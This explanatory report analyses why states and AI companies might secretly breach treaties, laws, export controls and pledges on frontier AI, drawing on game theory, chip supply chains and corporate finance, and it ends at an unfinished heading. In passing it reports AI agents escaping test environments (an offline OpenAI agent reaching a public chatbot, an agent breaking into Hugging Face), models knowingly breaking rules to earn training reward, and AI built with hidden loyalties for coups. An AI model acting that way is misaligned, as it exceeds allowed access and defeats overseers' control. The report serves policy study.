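# Why governments and companies might break limits on AI development, and what changes their incentives

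## Which limits on AI development exist, and what it means to break them

A limit on AI development is a treaty, domestic law, export control or public company pledge that restricts how governments and companies build artificial intelligence. A breach is any action, open or hidden, that a limit forbids. Most limits in force or under discussion concern frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write software, find security holes in other people's software and carry out research, which makes them valuable to armies and companies but dangerous if people misuse them or lose control of them. A government or company that benefits when others obey a limit may benefit even more if it secretly breaks that limit itself.

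### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the computer feeds the network text, images and code, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After trillions of these predictions, the developer trains the network further on tasks with graded answers, such as programming problems, until it can carry out work in addition to continuing a text.

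To train an AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms (the design of the network and the method for training it), researchers who can develop and fix those algorithms, chips to do the calculations, and electricity to run the chips. "Compute" usually means the chips and the operations they perform. Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does three times the work of Nvidia's H100 counts as three. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 30,000 H100s a little over three months. Including cooling, they draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

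These figures largely explain why proposals so often target large training runs. Algorithms and datasets are easy to copy, and researchers can change employers, but thirty thousand chips fill a building and come from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A regulator can also set a threshold for the number of operations in advance, whereas nobody knows how capable a model is until someone has trained and tested it. However, the number of operations is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes a weaker one as developers learn to get more out of each operation.

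### Breaking a limit and staying outside one

The word "violation" gets used loosely for four acts that have different consequences.

A state breaks a treaty when it does what it agreed with other states not to do. Usually no court can compel it to stop, so the other parties have to respond themselves. Under the general law of treaties, they may suspend their own obligations after a serious breach.

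Domestic laws bind companies whether or not they agreed to them, and the state can fine or close a company that breaks one. Governments, however, can repeal their own laws and often exempt themselves. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army that secretly trained a model solely for those purposes would not breach it.

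A company that breaks its own pledge normally damages its reputation but faces few other consequences, and it can publicly rewrite a pledge it finds inconvenient. However, a law can make some pledges binding, as California's SB 53 does by requiring large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish.

A government or company that refuses to join an agreement does not breach it. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its 1998 nuclear tests did not violate the treaty. Meta broke no rule in 2025 when it declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, though the AI Act still applies to it.

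Whether a party can hide a breach depends more on the particular duty than on the limit's legal form. Anyone can see when a company fails to publish a safety plan that the law requires. But unreported incidents, skipped safety tests, smuggled chips and undeclared training runs can stay hidden for some time. A state's refusal to join a treaty is public almost by definition, though the state may still conceal how far its work has gone. The term "covert project" is best kept for AI development that a state or company hides because a limit forbids it or requires it to be declared, not for ordinary commercial secrecy.

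### No treaty, and a summit that did not start one

No treaty caps AI development. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit compute or capability.

The United States and China came closest to the subject when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which says they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI), with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between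 their militaries, but that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by a year or more.

Those outcomes don't oblige either state to train less, declare a training run or admit an inspector, so neither can breach them by building a more powerful model, even in secret. Bharath Reddy, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India, argues in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* that this is about as much as could be expected. Reddy thinks incident notification is the most feasible area of cooperation, followed by common evaluation methods and controls on who may use dangerous capabilities. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, pointed to another obstacle in an interview with the same newspaper. The best-known American proposal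 to slow down, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, includes measures to preserve the US lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Beijing is likely to weigh those measures along with the safety benefits.

### Laws in force

The domestic laws mostly regulate how a company documents, tests and reports on its models. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a consensus is emerging that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks.

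In the EU, the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A company running a covert project would most plainly breach the duty to notify, provided it meant to sell in Europe. The Act largely exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market.

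California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must also summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the state laws and finds that their "critical safety incidents" include cases where a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer's controls. New York's RAISE Act contains similar duties but does not take effect until January 2027, so no company can breach it yet. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three states caps the size of a training run.

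Most of a company's binding obligations in China depend on whether it offers generative AI to the public on the mainland, Zhao explained to The Indian Express. Such a company may need a security assessment and a filing before launch, it must label and police content afterwards, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, goes further but is only guidance. It covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and includes a recommendation that developers validate safety during training. A Chinese laboratory that trained a very strong model and kept it for internal use would seem to fall outside most of the binding duties. Zhao adds that releasing a model's weights for download may not clearly count as a public service either.

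US export controls on chips work differently, since they restrict an input to AI development, and only for other countries. They have also changed considerably within a year, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None of those had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. On 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Congress may tighten the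 controls again. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the last committee chairman has cleared three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed.

Hidden breaches of chip export controls are already a concern. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official who now runs a technology analysis firm, believes that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China, including some at military research organisations (NPR, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that the company had not knowingly sold to customers who would divert the chips. Allen's figure is his own judgement, but the blacklisting of Megaspeed suggests that Commerce also takes diversion seriously.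 The case also shows why it helps to distinguish the four acts. Smuggling the chips breaks American law, but China never promised to do without them, and a Chinese developer who rented them abroad before the November rule was using a gap in the law.

### Pledges

The broadest current pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, signed it. It commits each firm to internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*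 (2026) records that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting. Microsoft did not sign the accord, however, so it has no commitments under it to break.

The companies have since accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They agreed to have a safety team, an auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Outsiders would notice if a company missed the first deadline, but a company could meet it by hiring an undemanding auditor. The accord is therefore easy to keep and gives outsiders little to check.

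A June 2026 executive order set up another voluntary arrangement that lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its wider release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out using the arrangement for mandatory licensing.

Some companies also limit their own AI development unilaterally. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He still considers a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

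### Bills before Congress

No federal statute yet imposes general safety duties on frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most developed proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. According to *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026), a fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further.

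| Bill | What it would add | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan has revised the July bill, so far without her original Republican co-author |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before a company may release an advanced model | Sen. Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
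| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence; a pause on advanced development until a new department sets safeguards | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar have introduced it |

For covert projects, the stage at which a rule applies matters more than its general strictness. A licence for release does not cover a model that its developer never releases. The SAFE AI draft would also require tests before internal use, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the break-in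 began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill would apparently not have covered it.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, under a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring therefore considers the scope and timing of any new AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Some vocabulary from game theory

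Whether a party keeps a limit depends partly on what it expects others to do. Game theory has standard terms for describing such choices. Suppose two villages, North and South, fish the same lake and have agreed on a quota. Each must decide whether to keep to the quota without seeing how much the other catches. A payoff is the value a party places on an outcome after accounting for its drawbacks and risks. The first number in each cell of the table is North's payoff, and the second is South's.

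| | South keeps the quota | South overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps the quota | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| North overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South keeps the quota, North gets 5 by overfishing and 3 by restraint. If South overfishes, North gets 1 by overfishing and 0 by restraint. North does better by overfishing either way, so overfishing is its dominant strategy. The same is true for South. Both therefore overfish and get 1 each. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither village can do better by changing only its own choice, even though both would prefer the 3 each would get if both showed restraint. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Reddy's opinion piece in The Indian Express describes AI in much these terms, arguing that companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries cannot because of other countries. The conclusion depends on the payoffs, but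 Reddy does not put numbers on them.

Suppose instead that the fish breed so slowly that even one village's overfishing damages next year's catch, and a village that overfishes alone ends up with 2 instead of 5. North now does best by keeping the quota if South keeps it (3 against 2), and by overfishing if South overfishes (1 against 0). Neither village has a dominant strategy, and the game becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual overfishing. A reliable count of the neighbour's catch could be enough for both villages to keep the quota. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the villages play only once, the same count changes nothing unless a penalty or a reward comes with it.

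## What a government could gain from secret or prohibited AI development

What each government would gain by breaking the limit determines which of the two fishing games they are playing. The two governments are usually those of the United States and China, whose companies lead the field. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as a competent person, and superintelligence, which would far outdo people at nearly all of it. Several of the motives for breaking a limit don't depend on achieving either.

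### A decisive lead

The most a government could gain is a lead that rivals could never close. AI systems already help to write the software for their successors. If each generation sped up work on the next by enough, a state a few months ahead could soon be very far ahead. It might then be able to locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an effective missile defence, and a nuclear-armed rival could no longer deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The first-mover advantage, meaning how much more a party gains by reaching a capability first rather than second, would then be enormous. A breach that gains such a lead before others can respond is called a breakout.

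*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives examples of people who think in these terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely for superintelligence. The same year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. The newspaper adds that he seemed to have in mind Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so the remark may overstate what the government believes.

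Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how much difference AI would make. One of them, the political scientist James Fearon, thinks that nuclear deterrence would survive it. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. The attacker also cannot rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, so it would be risking its own cities on an untested plan.

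An economic lead would build up more slowly. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reports in *Китай отговори* that the Chinese government backs AI as a source of industrial productivity. But a country grows richer by using AI in its factories and offices, which is difficult to do secretly. Economic gain is therefore a better reason to stay outside an agreement than to run a covert project, except perhaps one that uses a hidden model for research and sells the results.

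### Insurance against a cheating rival

A government that would rather keep a limit may still break it if it suspects that a rival is already doing so. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme, later said he had believed that the United States was running one too. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Kreps, whose chapter draws on Robert Jervis's classic account, argues that AI makes the problem worse because progress lies in datasets, code and private computing clusters, which outsiders cannot count as they count missiles.

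Katzke and Futerman (2025) give a numerical example in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China builds one, which would end either in loss of control or with the United States at China's mercy. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, they will build, because building carries the lower risk. Inspections that cut their 20% estimate to 5% would reverse the decision.

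American officials already reason this way, even without a treaty that China might break. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The evidence that China is racing is weaker than his remark suggests. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that much of the American lobbying about a race comes from the technology industry. They also warn that Chinese leaders may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting there is a race. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, says that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", though he does not speak for the government.

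Reliable inspection would weaken this motive most directly. A limit could also allow legal precautions, such as letting each side keep chips and trained staff in reserve so that it could restart quickly if the other cheated.

### Hacking, spying and bargaining

A state can benefit from better hacking tools without being far ahead of anyone. A model that finds flaws in software gives an intelligence agency a way into foreign networks, but each flaw is useful only until the software's owner learns of it and repairs it, so the agency has to keep its findings secret. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that "certain nations and organizations" can now find vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking tasks, and that foreign spy agencies use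 AI to collect state and commercial secrets. Chen was describing a threat to China, but a security service that believes its rivals have such tools will probably want them too. The motive weakens if defenders can repair their software first, or if lawful models can already do most of what the agency needs.

A lead may also help in negotiations. According to *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Guancha, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner likewise expected a strong American lead to let Washington oversee an international safety regime.

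An AI lead may not win many concessions from a country that controls something the leader needs. China has such leverage in critical minerals. The day before Bessent spoke, it restricted exports to ten American entities, including two large rare-earth companies. In his speech, Bessent threatened retaliation against anyone who tried to "weaponise supply chains" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). When the United States tightened its chip controls in November, China's Commerce Ministry again threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

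Secret development also gives a government little leverage. A rival will not make concessions over a capability it does not know about, and a government that reveals a prohibited model as a bargaining chip also reveals that it broke the limits.

### Power at home

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize a state. Rulers and plotters have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who have sometimes refused to carry out orders. If AI systems can do the same work, people can no longer block a seizure of power by refusing. A head of government might deploy systems that are loyal to the leader rather than to the law. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear neutral. Or a few insiders might keep the best models for strategy, hacking or weapons design to themselves.

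Katzke and Futerman argue that in a democracy, whoever controlled a system able to defeat foreign armies, whether a company, a project head or a security agency, would have the same military advantage over everyone else in the country.

No AI-assisted coup has happened, and the argument rests on what AI may soon be able to do. The motive still matters when designing a limit, because it does not depend on what rivals do and would persist even under a perfectly verified treaty. It is probably strongest for a ruler who fears the army or the secret police. The remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose are mostly domestic: AI systems that refuse to assist a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access so that no single office monopolises the strongest models.

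### Why leaders and followers want different things

A state that is ahead loses from any arrangement that gives others time to catch up. According to an article in War on the Rocks, such a state may refuse even to declare its training runs if it expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly, because advance warning would only help its rivals. The article says a state that expects to fall behind may welcome such monitoring. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If a leading state did sign a limit, it would probably be most tempted to break it by continuing development in secret while everyone else stopped.

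A country that is behind in AI would stay behind if development stopped. An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that China would refuse a slowdown because its models are closing the gap, it is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, and it may be able to connect data centres to the grid without a political fight. A slowdown would come just as those advantages began to matter. The energy argument is the newspaper's own inference. In public, Chinese officials have objected mainly to confrontation and containment. WYSO reports that the Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times called his plan, which includes curbs on chip sales, a "Cold War playbook". According to Vesti.bg, China's leaders treat domestic regulation and international competition as separate matters, and regulate AI strictly at home while rejecting outside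 limits on its development.

If a follower did sign, it would be tempted to let the leader stop and then catch up in secret. Copying from the leader's models makes catching up cheaper. US agencies said in September that Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American systems, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless.

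Having to declare training runs would hurt the leading country more than the one behind it, while the follower would lose more from a freeze that holds each country at its present level. A cap set at the leader's current level would let the follower catch up legally, but the leader would have to accept losing its lead.

### When a state hides its programme, and when an agency hides it from the state

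Governments that want to deter enemies, impress allies or bargain need others to see at least the results of their work. Kreps suggests that democracies may value open testing because it can signal restraint or build alliances, while authoritarian governments and any state counting on a temporary lead may resist exposure. Secrecy helps when a rival that learned of the work could copy it, catch up or attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, lists concealment as one way to make an attack on AI facilities look unlikely to succeed.

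According to War on the Rocks, both sides may prefer to warn each other if they expect development to continue, if neither thinks a small lead will last, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise would outweigh the benefit of concealment. Turning inspectors away is weak evidence of a breach, because even a state that keeps the limit may do so. The chips that train a model may also serve intelligence analysis and military programmes, and an inspector could learn which sites do such work and how fast the country can mobilise its compute.

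Sometimes a government's leaders do not know that one of its agencies is breaking a limit. President Nixon renounced toxin weapons in 1970 and ordered the destruction of American stocks, but a CIA officer kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in an agency laboratory, and the Senate learned of it only in 1975. An intelligence service working on AI would have its own mission, a classified budget, and staff who expect more blame for missing a foreign breakthrough than for bending a rule. Political leaders may also keep their instructions vague so that they can deny knowledge later. But somebody senior has to approve the money for thirty thousand chips and forty megawatts of power, so an agency acting alone is more likely to skip a required test, or to further train an existing model on hacking tasks, than to build a new frontier model.

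### What a breach could cost

A government has to weigh these gains against the chance of an accident. A covert team has fewer outsiders to catch its mistakes, and it can easily cut safety work if it is in a hurry. Rendall and colleagues point out that some current AI systems knowingly break their rules when doing so earns a reward in training.

Retaliation could start with trade measures or cyberattacks and escalate to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, particularly while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is clearly improving itself very quickly, and cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles.

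Allies may also stop cooperating with a government that breaks the limits. American AI companies rely on chips made in Taiwanese factories with Dutch machines, so a breach that angered those partners could leave the United States without the chips it needs for the next model. China has less foreign chip supply to lose, but it is seeking other governments' support through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026, and proof of a covert project would hurt its claim to govern AI responsibly.

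Finally, a rival could steal the model, leaving the state to bear all the consequences of breaking the limits while sharing the benefits. Even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the RAND collection that frontier companies are far from ready to stop skilled state attackers. Strictly isolating the project would help, but Katzke and Futerman note that this may deter talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places that a single attack could destroy.

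### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman use these costs to argue against racing at all. They grant the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then ask what follows if a rival believes the same.

The rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it is finished. They see only three ways for the racing state to avoid that risk. First, the rival may not have understood what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. Second, the state may keep the project secret, which they consider unlikely given the energy, supplies and staff involved. Third, the rival may think it can still win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time for safety. Good security does not solve the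 problem, because a rival that can steal the work will keep pace, and one that cannot has more reason to attack.

Even if a state succeeds in building a system that can defeat every army, that system can also destroy the state if it escapes control. A decisive lead requires a sudden jump in ability, which leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. If the state does keep control, a few people command a power that no court or parliament can check, so an American project could end the democracy it was meant to defend.

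They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, which is the coordination game of the second fishing example. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine. That threshold depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the chance would have to exceed one half, and above 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

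The trap applies to a government that believes AI could give it a decisive lead, but not to one that wants better hacking tools or a stronger position in trade talks, because those gains do not threaten a rival's survival. A ruler who wants more power at home would see the loss of checks and balances as a benefit. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that secrecy would fail, since a government confident of hiding its work until the end has much less reason to fear an attack.

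### Would speed be safer, and would a lead last?

Kreps instead sees the danger in the long period before AGI, when each government has to guess what the other can do. The precedent is the early Cold War, when both superpowers were deeply uncertain about each other and faced crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps argues that rivals would form stable expectations sooner if development went faster and they could follow it through published test results, training scale and energy use. AGI might even help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a move.

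Brundage replies that speed leads companies to cut corners. He writes that they used to hold some models back for months, but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while many people now expect it within a decade, so the uncertain period may be short even without acceleration. Most importantly, the benefit she describes comes from openness as much as from speed, and she concedes that a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose out. Her argument counts against limits that slow everyone down without revealing anything, but it does not support a covert project, which would add to the uncertainty she fears.

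A government would gain little from breaking limits on AI if its lead could not last, and rivals would have little reason to start a war over the breach. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and The Straits Times describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, as nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost. Even so, a few months with a superior hacking tool can be well worth having. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a government convinced that the winner takes everything may race or attack even if Fearon is right that nobody can win outright.

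### Questions to ask about a particular government

The answers should come from budgets, procurement and past conduct as well as from speeches, which often serve a domestic purpose.

- Do its leaders believe that the first state to reach some capability would stay ahead for good? If so, which capability, and how soon do they expect it?
- Do they think they are ahead or behind, and is the gap closing?
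- How likely do they think it is that their main rival is cheating, and what inspection result would change their minds?
- Could lawful models already give their intelligence services most of what they want?
- Who would control a hidden model, and could a court, a parliament or another agency stop them from using it at home?
- Which agencies have enough chips, money and legal exemptions to act without asking?
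- What do allies and trading partners supply that the country could not replace, and would they really withhold it?
- Could the government protect the finished model from theft? If not, how much would a few months' use be worth?

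## What a company could gain from breaking or hiding from the rules

Companies build nearly all frontier models, so most breaches of a limit would begin with executives rather than ministers. Executives would have enough reason to break a limit even if the resulting model could not disarm a nuclear power, because customers and investors prefer the developer with the best model and a rival could win them over within months.

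### What a lead is worth in money

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing in November 2026 show what is at stake for one company. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, about 47% more than in the quarter before. If revenue would otherwise have risen another 47% in the next quarter, a limit that delayed this growth by six weeks would reduce that quarter's revenue by about $4 billion. The loss would probably be smaller, because existing models would keep selling while a new one was delayed. Growth had also slowed from 144% in the second quarter, as Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* reports. But even if the loss were only a quarter as large, the company would gain about $1 billion in revenue by ignoring a six-week limit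 once.

Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, more money than it has. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure, and $70 billion is due within a year. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and its listing has since raised $81 billion. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to pay for the chips whether or not a regulator lets it sell what they produce.

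Some of Anthropic's financing gets more expensive if sales disappoint. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes an agreement under which Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) to the chip company Broadcom. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, a difference of about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Fixed costs like these give a company a reason to break rules that would reduce its sales, but they also make a penalty that stops sales more damaging. If a regulator took the company's models off the market for three months, it would still have to pay those costs. Heavy commitments therefore make a hidden breach more attractive than open defiance.

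Investors want growth too, and some are also suppliers. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon booked a $9.5 billion pretax gain on its stake in Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Anthropic also rents much of its compute from Amazon and Google. Cloud providers are among the few outsiders who might notice an undeclared training run, and these two profit when Anthropic grows. A regulator should not rely on them to report one, although their stakes don't mean they would conceal it.

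Employees own shares and options, so they get richer if their company takes the lead. But many of them also care about safety and could work elsewhere. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and competitors took more interest in the practice once they heard this. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a letter in which lab employees called for the ability to slow development. Employees are also the most likely to know about a breach and report it.

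A government that depends on a company's models has reasons to be lenient with it. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an inquiry into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. An AI developer might hope for similar protection if an army used its models every day. Government customers can also punish a company for limiting how they use its models. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk because the company would not allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

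CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that some ways of making money from AI create more demand for safety and security than others. Among private customers, a bank that lets an AI agent move money will presumably scrutinize safety and security more closely than someone using a free chatbot.

### Models that no customer sees

A company can profit from a frontier model without releasing it, mainly by using it to build the next one. The hidden model can write training code, run experiments and look for more efficient algorithms. The company can then sell the successor openly without disclosing that the hidden model helped build it.

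This help already seems substantial. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the increase came from AI.

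Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waits in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, which limits the delay because that model is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), a member of the forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

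These figures also suggest how much a company might gain by secretly ignoring such a rule while its rivals obeyed. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the gain could be as large as the usual gap between them. The estimates come from an uncertain forecast, and a company would gain less if its rivals cheated too.

Outsiders learn about a released model from its customers and independent tests. A model used only inside the company leaves fewer traces, since it can run on chips that would otherwise serve customers, and the data centre's total power draw doesn't change. California requires summaries of internal risk, but the developer writes them. A waiting period would be hard to audit even for someone inside the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, and that Anthropic decides what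 counts as safety research.

In September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a network flaw and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed all this itself, and outsiders might never have heard of the incident if it hadn't.

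*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) explains why secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, using a model of two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. Each firm can hold back partly because it would see its rival pull ahead and could respond. If a firm's progress stays hidden until deployment, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more from speeding up. In the model, a hidden system brings its owner no benefit until it is deployed. A system that speeds up research benefits its owner immediately, so the real temptation may be stronger than the model implies.

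### Who pays if something goes wrong

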